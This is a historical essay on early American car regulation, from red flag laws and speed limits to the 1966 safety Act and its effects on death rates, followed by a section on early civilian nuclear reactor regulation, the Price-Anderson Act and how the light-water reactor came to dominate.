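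## American cars: early rules for drivers, late rules for vehicles

American states began to regulate motorists within a few years of the first cars. For six decades they set speed limits, registered vehicles and licensed drivers, but they mostly let manufacturers build what they liked, apart from rules on items such as lamps, brakes and horns. Congress did not address the design of cars until 1966, a year in which 50,894 people died on the roads.

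### Did any state enforce a red flag law?

A few American states had laws like Britain's that required someone to walk ahead of a steam vehicle. Vermont passed one in 1894. According to VTDigger's *Then Again Early Motor Vehicles in Vermont Made Unfortunate History* (2022), it made the person in charge of the vehicle send someone "of mature age" at least an eighth of a mile (220 yards) ahead, with a red light at night. The distance in the British Act of 1865 was sixty yards. Vermont's law is not a clear example of a premature rule, although it came four years before the state's first car, a Stanley steamer. It covered any "carriage, vehicle or engine propelled by steam", and steam traction engines were already in use on American farms and roads. The legislature seems to have repealed it in 1900, when Vermont must have had only a handful of cars.

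New York had a very similar law, and a judge there had to consider how it applied to a car. In October 1898 Jonathan West was driving through Rochester in a steam carriage he had built himself when a laundry's delivery horse took fright and bolted. A city court awarded the laundry $42.45, including $25 for the horse's increased nervousness. West appealed, and the judge in *Nason v. West* (1900), a New York County Courts case, found for him. The judge accepted that the walker law's wording was broad enough to cover West's machine, but said that the legislature had passed it before cars were in use and had aimed it at traction engines. He added that a man sent so far ahead would never have met the laundry's driver and so could not have warned him. In *Mason v. West* (1901), the New York Appellate Division restored the laundry's award based on the evidence of negligence, without mentioning the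 walker law.

English judges faced the same problem in 1881 with Parkyns's steam tricycle and applied their statute literally. The New York judge interpreted an equally broad law according to its purpose, and the law did West no harm. This was only one county judge's view, and another might have read the law differently. Still, neither state's record shows a court punishing a motorist for having nobody walking in front, and the common belief that American states enforced red flag laws against cars remains unproven.

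Jalopnik's *This Governor Vetoed America's Worst Automotive Law* repeats, without giving a source, a more colourful story that is probably false. In the story, Pennsylvania's legislature voted unanimously in 1896 that any motorist who met livestock must stop, take the car apart and hide the parts behind bushes, and only the governor's veto saved the industry. But the state constitution, as reproduced in 50 Constitutions' *Biennial meetings; special sessions*, provided for regular sessions only every second year, and the *List of Pennsylvania state legislatures* shows the 1895–1896 legislature sitting in 1895, so no regular session was due in 1896. The governor could have called a special session, but nobody who tells the story mentions one.

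The wording more likely came from a newspaper joke. The Latham Mirror's *Rules of the Road* (1913) is a list of spoof rules from a "Farmers' Anti-Automobile Society". Under one rule, if a horse refuses to pass a car, the motorist must take the car apart "as rapidly as possible" and hide the pieces in the grass. Other rules require cars to be green in spring and white in winter. Mays (2018), in *Rules of the Road*, traces versions back to a car magazine of September 1908 and describes a copy that a foot doctor handed out in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania's capital. Wisconsin Motorist (1910) adapted the list for motorcyclists, who were to hide the parts in their clothing and walk on. A reader may have mistaken one of these copies for a real bill.

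### Speed limits, registration and licences

The real early laws were milder. In 1901 Connecticut limited motor vehicles to 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 in the country. This Day in Automotive History's *Slow Down You Crazy Kids* describes this as the first state speed law written solely for motor vehicles. New York began to register cars the same year. In 1903 Massachusetts and Missouri became the first states to require drivers' licences, though at first these were little more than receipts. Rhode Island introduced a driving test in 1908. South Dakota was the last state to start licensing drivers, in 1954.

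Several of these laws protected the incumbent technology, the horse. A New York provision of 1901, which *Murphy v. Wait* quotes as amended in 1903, required drivers to stop at once when anyone with a restive horse raised a hand. A Massachusetts law of 1905 let towns ban cars from particular roads, and the state's chief justice, Knowlton, wrote an opinion on a driver convicted of using a closed highway in Ashfield. In Vermont, a rich horse breeder named Joseph Battell tried to get cars banned from the road past his inn. When his bill failed, he put barriers and debris in the road, and the legislature made that a crime, as VTDigger recounts.

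These rules did not visibly slow the adoption of cars. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) estimates in its *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) that the number of registered vehicles in the country grew from 8,000 in 1900 to 468,500 in 1910. The number might have grown faster without the rules, but a limit of 12 or 15 miles an hour still left the car quicker than a horse-drawn wagon on most journeys, which the British limit of four miles an hour had not.

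The limits were also easy to change, and legislatures raised them as cars and roads improved. By September 1923 California allowed 35 miles an hour. The Orange County Plain Dealer (1923) reported that drivers habitually exceeded even this limit, and that officers said the abolition of speed traps had made arrests practically impossible.

Differences between state laws were a bigger nuisance for anyone who drove across a border. By 1906 there was enough motor law for a New York lawyer, Xenophon Huddy, to publish a treatise, *The Law of Automobiles*, which reached a second edition three years later (Huddy, 1909). Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a national conference on street safety in 1924. It produced a Uniform Vehicle Code for states in 1926 and a model traffic ordinance for cities in 1928. Both were templates that legislatures could adopt, amend or ignore.

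### The Selden patent

In these years a private patent was the most serious legal threat to new car makers. George Selden, a patent lawyer in Rochester, had applied in 1879 for a patent on a road vehicle with a petrol engine, and he kept the application alive with amendments until 1895. Patents then ran for seventeen years from the date of grant, so the delay moved his monopoly from a period with no car industry to one in which an industry was about to appear.

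A maker of electric cabs bought control of Selden's patent in 1899 and began to sue. In 1903 a group of established petrol-car companies settled and formed the Association of Licensed Automobile Manufacturers, which collected a royalty of 1.25 percent of the price of each car and decided which other firms could have a licence. Henry Ford did not get one but kept building cars, and the patent's owners sued him and won in 1909. In January 1911, when the patent had less than two years left, an appeals court held that it was valid but covered only cars with the type of engine Selden had described, which almost nobody used.

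Here incumbent firms did control entry, with no safety rule involved, but it is unclear how much they restricted it. By Foreman-Peck's count, nearly twice as many firms entered the industry in America as in Britain in the decade to 1904, and the association was suing the most successful newcomer. The royalty was small, and a firm willing to risk a lawsuit could refuse to pay it. The threat of a lawsuit may have put off investors in firms that are now forgotten, which a count of entrants can't show.

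### Cincinnati's vote on speed governors

By the early 1920s, traffic deaths had made car design a political question. FHWA counts 17,870 deaths in 1923, about fifteen times as many as in 1909. Many of the people killed in cities were pedestrians, and many of those pedestrians were children.

Cincinnati had tried rules for drivers. Its 1917 traffic laws limited cars to eight miles an hour in the business district, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Cars still came to kill more than 100 people a year in the city. In 1923 residents proposed a rule for vehicles. Their ballot measure would have required every vehicle in the city to carry a governor, a mechanical device that would stop it from going faster than 25 miles an hour (Dawid, *Traffic Fatalities*, 2012). Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) reports that 42,000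 people signed the petition, in a city of about 400,000.

A speed limit works only if a police officer sees the offence and can prove it, and California's officers were complaining that they could do neither. The proposed governor would have limited a car's speed everywhere and at all times. The objection was that this would include country roads outside Cincinnati, where 35 miles an hour might be safe and legal. Drivers could also have tampered with the device, and it was unclear how the city would have enforced the rule on cars from elsewhere.

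Car dealers saw the measure as a threat to their main selling point, speed. They organised against it, wrote to every car owner in the city and paid for newspaper advertisements. Voters rejected it that November. Norton regards the campaign as a turning point for the industry nationally. Until then, many dealers and motor clubs had gone along with local safety councils that blamed speeding drivers. Afterwards, they put money and staff into promoting an explanation of road deaths that did not blame speed itself.

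If the measure had passed, it would have been one of the first American rules on what a car could do rather than what its driver did. It is hard to say whether it would have been premature. It would have saved some lives in the city, since the force of an impact rises with the square of speed. If many cities had copied it, it might also have held back the design of engines, tyres and brakes. Or cities might have dropped it after a few years, as states did with their 12-mile-an-hour limits.

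### Who changed the rules of the street?

In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, adapted from his book, Norton shows that before 1920 Americans crossed streets wherever they wished and let their children play in them, and that the law generally supported them. In 1921, an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet ordinance requiring pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. In 1923, a New York traffic judge explained that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw. As late as 1926, pedestrians in Chicago could legally use any part of any road.

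Norton argues that by 1930 a coalition of motor clubs, dealers and manufacturers that called itself "motordom" had reversed this. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned his allies that deaths would bring "almost unbearable restrictions" unless people learned that streets were for vehicles. The coalition worked on laws, engineering standards and manners. Its most effective tactic was to ridicule pedestrians as "jaywalkers", people too ignorant to know how to walk in a city ("jay" meant a country bumpkin). Los Angeles adopted a strict pedestrian ordinance in 1925 with help from the local motor club, and it became a basis for the model city ordinance of 1928.

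Other historians give the industry less credit. Scott Bottles, in *Los Angeles and the Automobile* (1987), describes residents who were fed up with crowded, badly run streetcars and deliberately chose the car. Clay McShane's *Down the Asphalt Path* (1994) dates the change in streets to the late nineteenth century, when cities began paving them with smooth asphalt for through traffic. Norton, by contrast, explicitly denies that the transformation was the choice of a democratic majority or the product of a free market.

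Some of his own evidence fits the other view. Cities were painting crosswalks by 1915, and the Joliet ordinance came before the Cincinnati campaign, so officials had begun to restrict walking without much prompting from a national lobby. Newspapers were using "jaywalker" by about 1910. Planetizen's *Traffic Fatalities* draws on the same research to claim that common law put the blame on the heavier vehicle, but that is too simple. The county judge in West's case wrote in 1900 that horses would have to get used to cars "or the driver take his chances". The number of registered vehicles nearly tripled in the 1920s, to 26.7 million, or more than one for every five Americans, so by the end of the decade politicians who favoured motorists were favouring many voters.

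The Cincinnati result could show that a well-funded campaign can defeat a popular measure, or that many people would sign a petition against child deaths but not accept a governor on their own car. Norton is most convincing on the details of the law, which organised groups write and few voters notice. The motor clubs drafted ordinances and lent experts, and nobody did the same for pedestrians.

Those ordinances lasted longer than the early speed limits. Virginia barred police from stopping people solely for jaywalking in 2021, California largely decriminalised it in 2023, and New York City legalised it in 2024, nearly a century after the model ordinance. People who cite the red flag seldom discuss this kind of regulatory lock-in, in which the rule favoured the new technology over the people already using the streets.

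### The 1966 Act

For forty years after Cincinnati, officials and car makers described road safety as a matter of engineering, education and enforcement, and in practice "engineering" meant the engineering of roads. Meanwhile, a few researchers began to study what kills people in a crash. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane collision in the First World War, published a study in 1942 of people who had survived falls from great heights. He concluded that the body can withstand enormous forces if something spreads them over space and time. For cars, this meant that people died in the "second collision", when they hit the steering column, dashboard or road, and that designers could make this collision survivable even if they couldn't prevent the first.

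A Cornell University project that grew out of his work collected crash reports from the early 1950s. It found that people thrown out of cars were far more likely to die, which suggested a need for better door latches and for seat belts. Ford responded by making stronger latches and a dished steering wheel standard on its 1956 models and offering padding and lap belts as options. Sales that year were disappointing, and the industry concluded that safety did not sell, though the 1956 Ford had other problems. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959.

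By 1960 engineers knew a good deal about crash protection, but most buyers got little of it. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015), a statistician at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), measures how dangerous the average car on the road was, leaving aside changes in drivers, roads and medicine. His index of this risk, set at 100 for 1955, had fallen only to 99.6 by 1960.

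Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, made this public in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. The book is remembered for its opening chapter on the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined car that Nader said was liable to spin or roll over. That chapter was the book's weakest, and a federal study in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars. In the more important chapters, Nader set out the crash research and asked why manufacturers had not used it. Sales were modest until General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life. In March 1966 the company's president apologised to him at a televised Senate subcommittee hearing.

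Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that summer without a vote against it, and President Johnson signed it in September. The Act required a new federal agency, which became NHTSA in 1970, to write safety standards for all new vehicles. The standards had to be practicable and stated in objective terms, so that a manufacturer could test its own cars and know whether they passed. Congress gave the agency until the end of January 1967 to issue the first standards and directed it to base them on existing ones. The agency could do this because the government had already drawn up requirements for the cars it bought.

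The first twenty standards applied mainly to cars built from January 1968. They required:

- lap belts at all seats, and shoulder belts for the outer front seats of most cars
- a steering column that absorbs energy and does not spear the driver
- windscreens that a head is less likely to break through
- stronger door latches and hinges
- brakes with two separate hydraulic circuits, so that one leak does not disable them all

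Hardly any of this was new. General Motors, for instance, was already fitting energy-absorbing steering columns to its 1967 models. So the Act's first standards weren't premature in the sense of coming before anyone understood the technology.

Later standards were based on less experience, and two went wrong. Most 1974 models needed an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in October 1974, little more than a year after the first of those cars went on sale. The rule on frontal air bags took longer to fix. Its crash test used an unbelted dummy, which led manufacturers to use bags that inflated with great force. In the 1990s these bags killed small adults and children in crashes they would otherwise have survived. NHTSA eventually counted nearly 300 such deaths. It relaxed the test in 1997,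 and manufacturers redesigned the bags for the 1998 and 1999 models. Congress could end the interlock quickly because millions of voters had to use it every day, while few people noticed the air bag problem until deaths had accumulated.

### The long fall in death rates

Deaths per mile driven had been falling for more than half a century before the Act. The table's figures up to 2024 are from FHWA, and the last is from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

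| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1946 | 31,874 | 9.35 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives the newest official figure, an estimated 16,750 traffic deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles driven. This rate is best compared with the 1.05 for the same months of 2025, because the full-year rate for 2025 was higher. The earliest figures are much rougher because nobody measured how far Americans drove in 1909.

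The rate fell by about 3.1 percent a year from 1923 to 1966, when no federal standards existed, and by about 2.6 percent a year from 1966 to 2024. Because the decline was faster before the Act, the Act can't be assumed to explain the whole decline since. Better roads, traffic lights, driver licensing and medicine contributed in both periods, as did crowded roads and more city driving, which made crashes slower.

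But the earlier trend had stopped. The rate rose by 12 percent between 1961 and 1966, and because people were also driving more, deaths rose by 40 percent. The rate rose partly because the large generation born after the Second World War was learning to drive. It would have fallen again as those drivers grew older, with or without the Act, so a simple comparison of the years before and after the Act overstates its effect.

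Kahane separates the two influences for people in cars and light trucks, whose death rate per mile fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles and greater use of seat belts cut the risk by 56 percent, and everything else cut it by 57 percent. The two reductions multiply, so 44 percent of 43 percent, or about 19 percent, of the original risk remained. Most of the improvement from everything else came between 1965 and 1975, as the young drivers aged, new interstate highways opened and, near the end, an oil crisis and a national limit of 55 miles an hour took hold. Most of the improvement from vehicles and belts came after 1984, when states began to require people to wear the belts that had been in their cars for years.

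### Did safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago argued that the standards had saved no lives on balance. His paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, assumes that drivers accept some risk in return for getting somewhere sooner. If a belt or a padded dashboard made crashes less dangerous, people would therefore drive fast more often. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new equipment. To cancel that benefit, drivers would need to have about 20 percent more crashes of equal severity.

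Peltzman tested this by fitting a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 to 1965, using income, alcohol consumption, speed, the share of young drivers and a few other factors. He then used the model to predict the death rate from 1966 to 1972 without the standards. The actual rate was about the same. The results suggested that somewhat fewer people had died inside cars than without the standards and somewhat more outside them, as one would expect if protected drivers were taking more chances with other people's lives.

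The replies concentrated on Peltzman's model. Leon Robertson, a sociologist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, objected in 1977 that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the people drivers endanger. Motorcycling was booming, so their deaths would have risen anyway. He also pointed out that the totals included trucks, which many of the standards did not cover. In 1981 Robertson compared the fatal crashes of regulated and unregulated vehicles on the same roads from 1975 to 1978, and estimated that the standards had saved about 37,000 lives over the four years. Robert Crandall and John Graham reanalysed national time series in 1984 with more years of data. They found some sign of offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it.

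Another problem with Peltzman's 1975 result is that the effect he was looking for was small. Old cars stay on the road for a long time, and by Kahane's index the average car in 1975 was still less than 10 percent safer than in 1955. The effect in 1966 to 1972, the years Peltzman studied, must have been smaller still. A model that forecasts seven years ahead from nineteen annual observations can easily be wrong by that much, so his finding of no effect is weak evidence that there was none. The behaviour he described may well exist on a small scale. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav looked for it in 2003 using state seat-belt laws, which took effect on different dates. They found no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car, though belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had predicted.

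NHTSA's own total is much larger than any of these. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. The estimate starts from separate studies of each technology, which compare cars built just before and just after a model received it. Kahane then uses the record of actual deaths to estimate how many more people would have died without the equipment.

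One of his examples starts with 1,000 unbelted drivers who died in a certain type of frontal crash in 1960s cars, then adds safety equipment one device at a time. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121 of them. Three-point belts would have saved 369 of the remaining 879, leaving 510, and air bags about a quarter of those. The calculation applies each device's percentage only to the deaths that earlier equipment would not have prevented, so it counts no one twice.

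The total is a good estimate of the equipment's effect but a poor one of the Act's. It includes belts that people bought before 1968, improvements that no standard required, and the effect of state laws on wearing belts. Manufacturers would have introduced some of the rest without being required to, especially once buyers could compare crash-test scores. The method also takes the crashes as given, so it would miss any extra crashes caused by drivers who felt safer. The Act's share of the 613,501 depends on what manufacturers would have done without it, which nobody has observed.

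### What the delay cost

The number of lives lost by waiting until 1966 can still be estimated roughly. Each year of delay puts another year's cars on the road without the safety equipment, and they stay there until they are scrapped. Over those cars' lifetimes, about as many lives are lost as the equipment saves in one year once every car has it. By 1983, when most cars on the road had been built to the standards but few people wore belts, Kahane's index had fallen to 87. Applying that reduction to the 28,183 deaths in cars and light trucks in 1960 gives about 3,600 lives lost for each year of delay.

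This is probably too high for the first standards alone, because the cars of 1983 also had later improvements and manufacturers would have made some of the changes anyway. Halving it to allow for both gives 1,800 a year. The length of the delay is also debatable. Latches, padding and lap belts were ready by 1956, but the energy-absorbing column, one of the more valuable items, was not in mass production until the 1967 models. A five-year delay at the lower figure caused about 9,000 additional deaths, and a ten-year delay at the higher figure about 36,000. If Peltzman was right, the delay caused almost no additional deaths, but the later evidence is against him.

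Some of that delay did produce useful knowledge. If Congress had legislated in 1946, it would have had DeHaven's principle but almost no crash data, and might have required the wrong things. After about 1956 the case for waiting was much weaker. The remedies were known and fairly cheap, the harm was permanent, and Congress later showed, by repealing the interlock requirement, that it could undo a bad standard within two years.

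## The first American rules for civilian reactors, 1946 to 1966

Cars were on American roads before legislators wrote rules specifically for them, but in 1946 Congress created the agency that would regulate reactors, eleven years before the country had a full-scale civilian plant. The government had developed the technology in secret as a weapon, and until 1954 it allowed nobody else to own a reactor.

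### From government monopoly to private ownership

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also made the government the sole owner of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that made or used it. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe the fight over the bill as mainly one between civilian and military control. They find it ironic that some of the most conservative politicians in Congress, who had always opposed big government, championed this monopoly.

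The Act effectively banned power companies from building reactors. In 1953 firms told Congress that they could not make progress unless it relaxed the secrecy rules. But the ban probably did little harm, because no reactor at the time could have competed with coal, and the government was paying for the experiments that would show which designs worked.

Congress ended the monopoly in 1954, though the country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the decision mostly to the Cold War, because officials feared a loss of prestige if Britain or the Soviet Union developed nuclear power first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964.

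The new Act gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Some members of Congress had considered a separate agency for safety. Mazuzan and Walker explain that two agencies would have competed for the few people who understood reactors and might have worked against each other. The conflict of interest in having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power seemed minor by comparison.

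In practice, the AEC put promotion first. In January 1955 it offered help to companies that would build demonstration plants, including research in its own laboratories and seven years' free use of government fuel. Democrats in Congress thought this too slow. In 1956 they narrowly failed to pass a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself, each of a different design. The AEC's leaders wanted private industry to build the plants, so they had to show quickly that it would. Willard Libby, a commissioner, had warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

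### A licence in two steps

The AEC already had a committee, under the physicist Edward Teller, that had reviewed the safety of the government's own reactors since 1947. Engineers in other industries learned from failures, but Teller thought that a reactor failure might endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and then guarantee that it could not happen. If members could think of a worse plausible accident, they judged the analysis inadequate. The committee's first engineer told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, which hardly existed, and resigned after one meeting.

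The 1954 Act added a two-step procedure modelled on the communications law of 1934. A company first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC granted if the plans gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. When the plant was complete, the company needed a licence to load fuel and operate it. Construction could therefore start while tests continued, and the AEC could demand changes as the results came in.

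The AEC's first rules, issued in 1955 and 1956, contained few technical standards. Applicants had to describe the site, the design, the operating plan and the possible accidents, but the rules gave only general guidance on what was safe enough. AEC staff and Teller's committee, by then enlarged and renamed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, decided case by case. The staff group that reviewed hazards began as one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. The Act also required the AEC to regulate developmental plants as lightly as safety allowed, and every power reactor of the period counted as developmental.

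The AEC set few standards because it knew so little. Nobody knew, for example, how years of radiation would affect the steel in a reactor. The AEC did set numerical limits where it had data. Scientists had studied radiation injuries since the 1890s, and the rules that took effect in 1957 limited workers to about 0.3 rem (a unit of radiation's biological effect) a week. In 1961 the AEC cut this to an average of 5 rem a year, about a third of the earlier limit.

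Case-by-case judgement suits a technology that is still changing, because it doesn't commit anyone to an early standard. But it depends heavily on who is judging, and these judges worked for an agency that badly wanted reactors. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor designed to produce more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The safeguards committee reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The commissioners approved it on 2 August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". They refused to show the committee's report to the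 governor of Michigan.

Trade unions challenged the permit in court. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it, ruling that the AEC could wait until the operating licence stage to make its final safety finding. Justice William Douglas objected that the company would have spent millions by then, making it very difficult to refuse a licence. The plant got its licence, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. No dangerous amount of radiation reached the public, but the committee's doubts look reasonable in hindsight.

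### Who would pay for a disaster?

Many companies worried more about lawsuits than about licences. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, far more than they offered any other industry, but a severe accident could cost much more. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst case might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its Indian Point plant near New York but would not load fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government provided cover.

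Congress responded in August 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The government promised $500 million on top of the private $60 million, and the Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Walker and Wellock write that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the government's share rather arbitrarily, because he didn't want to give industry a "blank check". If losses exceeded the cap, victims would receive more only if Congress voted the money.

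Anderson also used the bill to tighten licensing. After the Detroit affair he wanted the safeguards committee to publish its reports on licence applications, and he wanted a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked both changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

The Act was a subsidy, as critics say, because it gave companies protection that no insurer would sell them. The subsidy's value depended on the chance of a disaster, which nobody knew. If a reactor had one chance in a million each year of causing Brookhaven's worst case, the expected damage beyond private insurance was about $7,000 a year. At one chance in ten thousand, it was about $700,000 a year, or roughly 1 percent of the price of a large plant in 1963. Neither sum would have stopped many projects. But these averages understate the cap's value to a company like General Electric, which might otherwise have lost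 all its other businesses because of one reactor.

Defenders of the Act say the industry would not have existed without it. Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies, which had good reason to exaggerate. Some had begun building before they were protected, though perhaps only because they expected to be. Still, few utilities would have run a plant if an accident there could cost them several times what they were worth, so the Act was probably both a subsidy to the industry and necessary for its growth.

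The scheme was also meant to be temporary. Congress gave it ten years, expecting that private insurers would then have enough experience to take over. Congress has renewed the Act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until 2065. The renewals gave Congress chances to change the terms, and since the 1970s reactor owners have gradually taken over the government's share of the cover. The cap on liability remains, though it is much higher. The Act is mixed evidence for the sunset clauses that Dickinson and Frazier recommend, and an example of a lasting early rule that helped the new technology.

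### How the light-water reactor won

In 1955 no reactor design was clearly the best. Designs differ mainly in the coolant, which carries heat away, and the moderator, which slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Competing designs used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or a gas coolant with a graphite moderator. Breeders, which need fast neutrons, used liquid sodium as a coolant and had no moderator. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

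Light water's advantage came from the navy's work on submarine reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work in 1975, describes this work in its official history, *Containing the Atom*. In 1946 the navy assigned Captain Hyman Rickover to study reactors for submarines, and he soon favoured light water. Under his direction, Westinghouse designed the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*. The AEC then chose Westinghouse to design the first large civilian power reactor, also under Rickover's direction, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. It began producing electricity in December 1957. General Electric, which had also worked for the government, developed a version in which the water boils inside the reactor and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

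The economist Robin Cowan made this history a standard example of technological lock-in. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) starts from the theory that some technologies improve as more people adopt them. An early lead brings experience, which lowers costs and attracts more orders, so an inferior design can win. Cowan argues that this happened with light water reactors. The navy's early adoption and heavy spending gave them a head start, and by the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was too well established to displace.

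Light water's head start is well documented, but it is harder to show that light water was inferior, because engineers never had as many plants of rival designs to learn from. Britain offers a partial test, since it chose gas-cooled reactors and opened its first nuclear power station in 1956, before Shippingport. Its second generation of gas-cooled plants had serious trouble, and Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, did not produce power until 1983. Poor management may explain much of that delay, but the British record still makes it doubtful that gas would have done better in America if it had started first.

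Safety rules had little to do with the American choice of light-water reactors. The AEC judged each design on its own evidence, partly because it wanted companies to try several, and the rules did not assume light water until later. Government purchasing mattered much more. The six pilot plants that Congress rejected in 1956 might have kept the competition between designs open longer, at some expense to taxpayers.

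### Orders ahead of experience

By 1962 orders for reactors had almost stopped, because small plants could not compete with coal. Manufacturers thought they could lower the cost per unit of power by building bigger plants, since a plant with twice the capacity does not need twice as many control rooms or foundations. With some federal money for design and research, Westinghouse sold Connecticut Yankee in December 1962 and San Onofre, in California, a month later.

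General Electric then offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, with no federal subsidy. The industry called this a turnkey contract, because the buyer would only need to turn a key to start the plant. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) puts capital costs for coal plants at $110 to $160 per kilowatt of capacity. Oyster Creek's price came to roughly $130, and its fuel would be cheaper than coal. Some coal companies responded by cutting their prices.

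General Electric expected to lose money on the plant. Philip Sporn, a former president of one of the country's largest power companies, told Congress that the price rested on extrapolation rather than experience. The two manufacturers sold thirteen turnkey plants before General Electric withdrew the offer in June 1966. Montgomery and Quirk cite estimates, which they call educated guesses, that the thirteen plants cost $2.3 billion to build and that the manufacturers lost almost half of that amount.

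Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the manufacturers tricked utilities with artificially low prices, because the worst cost increases began after the turnkey offers had ended and the manufacturers had no special way to foresee them. They add that utilities had other reasons to buy nuclear plants, which reduced their dependence on coal and their exposure to air pollution rules. State regulators also let utilities earn a return on the capital they invested, so an expensive plant could increase their permitted profits.

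Orders rose much faster than operating experience, as Montgomery and Quirk's figures show.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors in commercial operation at year's end | Their combined capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1 | 3 | 640 |
| 1963 | 4 | 5 | 780 |
| 1964 | 0 | 8 | 830 |
| 1965 | 7 | 9 | 902 |
| 1966 | 21 | 10 | 992 |
| 1967 | 31 | 9 | 1,004 |

Most of the operating reactors were small. Dresden, completed in 1959, had a capacity of 180 megawatts, and the Yankee plant in Massachusetts, which started in 1960, had 140. Connecticut Yankee, at 550 megawatts, was more than twice the size of anything then running. Manufacturers soon designed units of 800 and 1,000 megawatts, the largest of which would each produce about as much power as all ten reactors operating at the end of 1966.

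By the same figures, no commercial reactor larger than Indian Point, which opened in 1962 with 265 megawatts, entered service until 1968. From 1963 through 1967 utilities ordered 63 reactors, and by the mid-1960s a typical order was for about 600 megawatts. By the time Oyster Creek started in 1969, Walker and Wellock report, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units. Manufacturers had scaled up coal plants in the same way since the 1950s, apparently with success, and they built large margins of error into their calculations. But by the late 1960s the biggest coal plants were also proving unreliable.

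The larger size also created a safety problem. Reactor fuel continues to give off heat after the reactor shuts down, and it can melt if the cooling fails. Experts had been confident that in a small plant the containment building, a heavy shell around the reactor, would hold in the radiation even if the fuel melted. Larger reactors produced more of this heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. In 1966 the safeguards committee pressed the AEC to study the question. A task force reported in October 1967 that a meltdown could breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. By then utilities had ordered dozens of large plants.

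### Did the rules come too early?

The 1946 monopoly law is the clearest example of regulating a technology before it could do anything useful for civilians, and it shut companies out. But its purpose was to guard military secrets, and Congress replaced it after eight years, whereas Parliament took thirteen to drop the red flag requirement. Those who wanted the monopoly relaxed also had the government's support, unlike opponents of the red flag.

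The 1954 Act and Price-Anderson also came before Shippingport produced any power, and both helped the industry. The first let companies own reactors, and the second limited what an accident could cost them. Licensing was also quick. In Montgomery and Quirk's data, the four companies or groups that applied for construction permits in 1965 waited an average of seven and a half months, a small part of the time it took to build a plant.

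Technical standards for large reactors, by contrast, came after utilities had ordered the reactors. Percy and colleagues' view that early nuclear rules were too weak therefore fits this period better than the usual warning about premature rules. But blaming the AEC for not writing detailed standards for 1,000-megawatt plants in 1963 would be unfair, because nobody knew enough then to write good ones.

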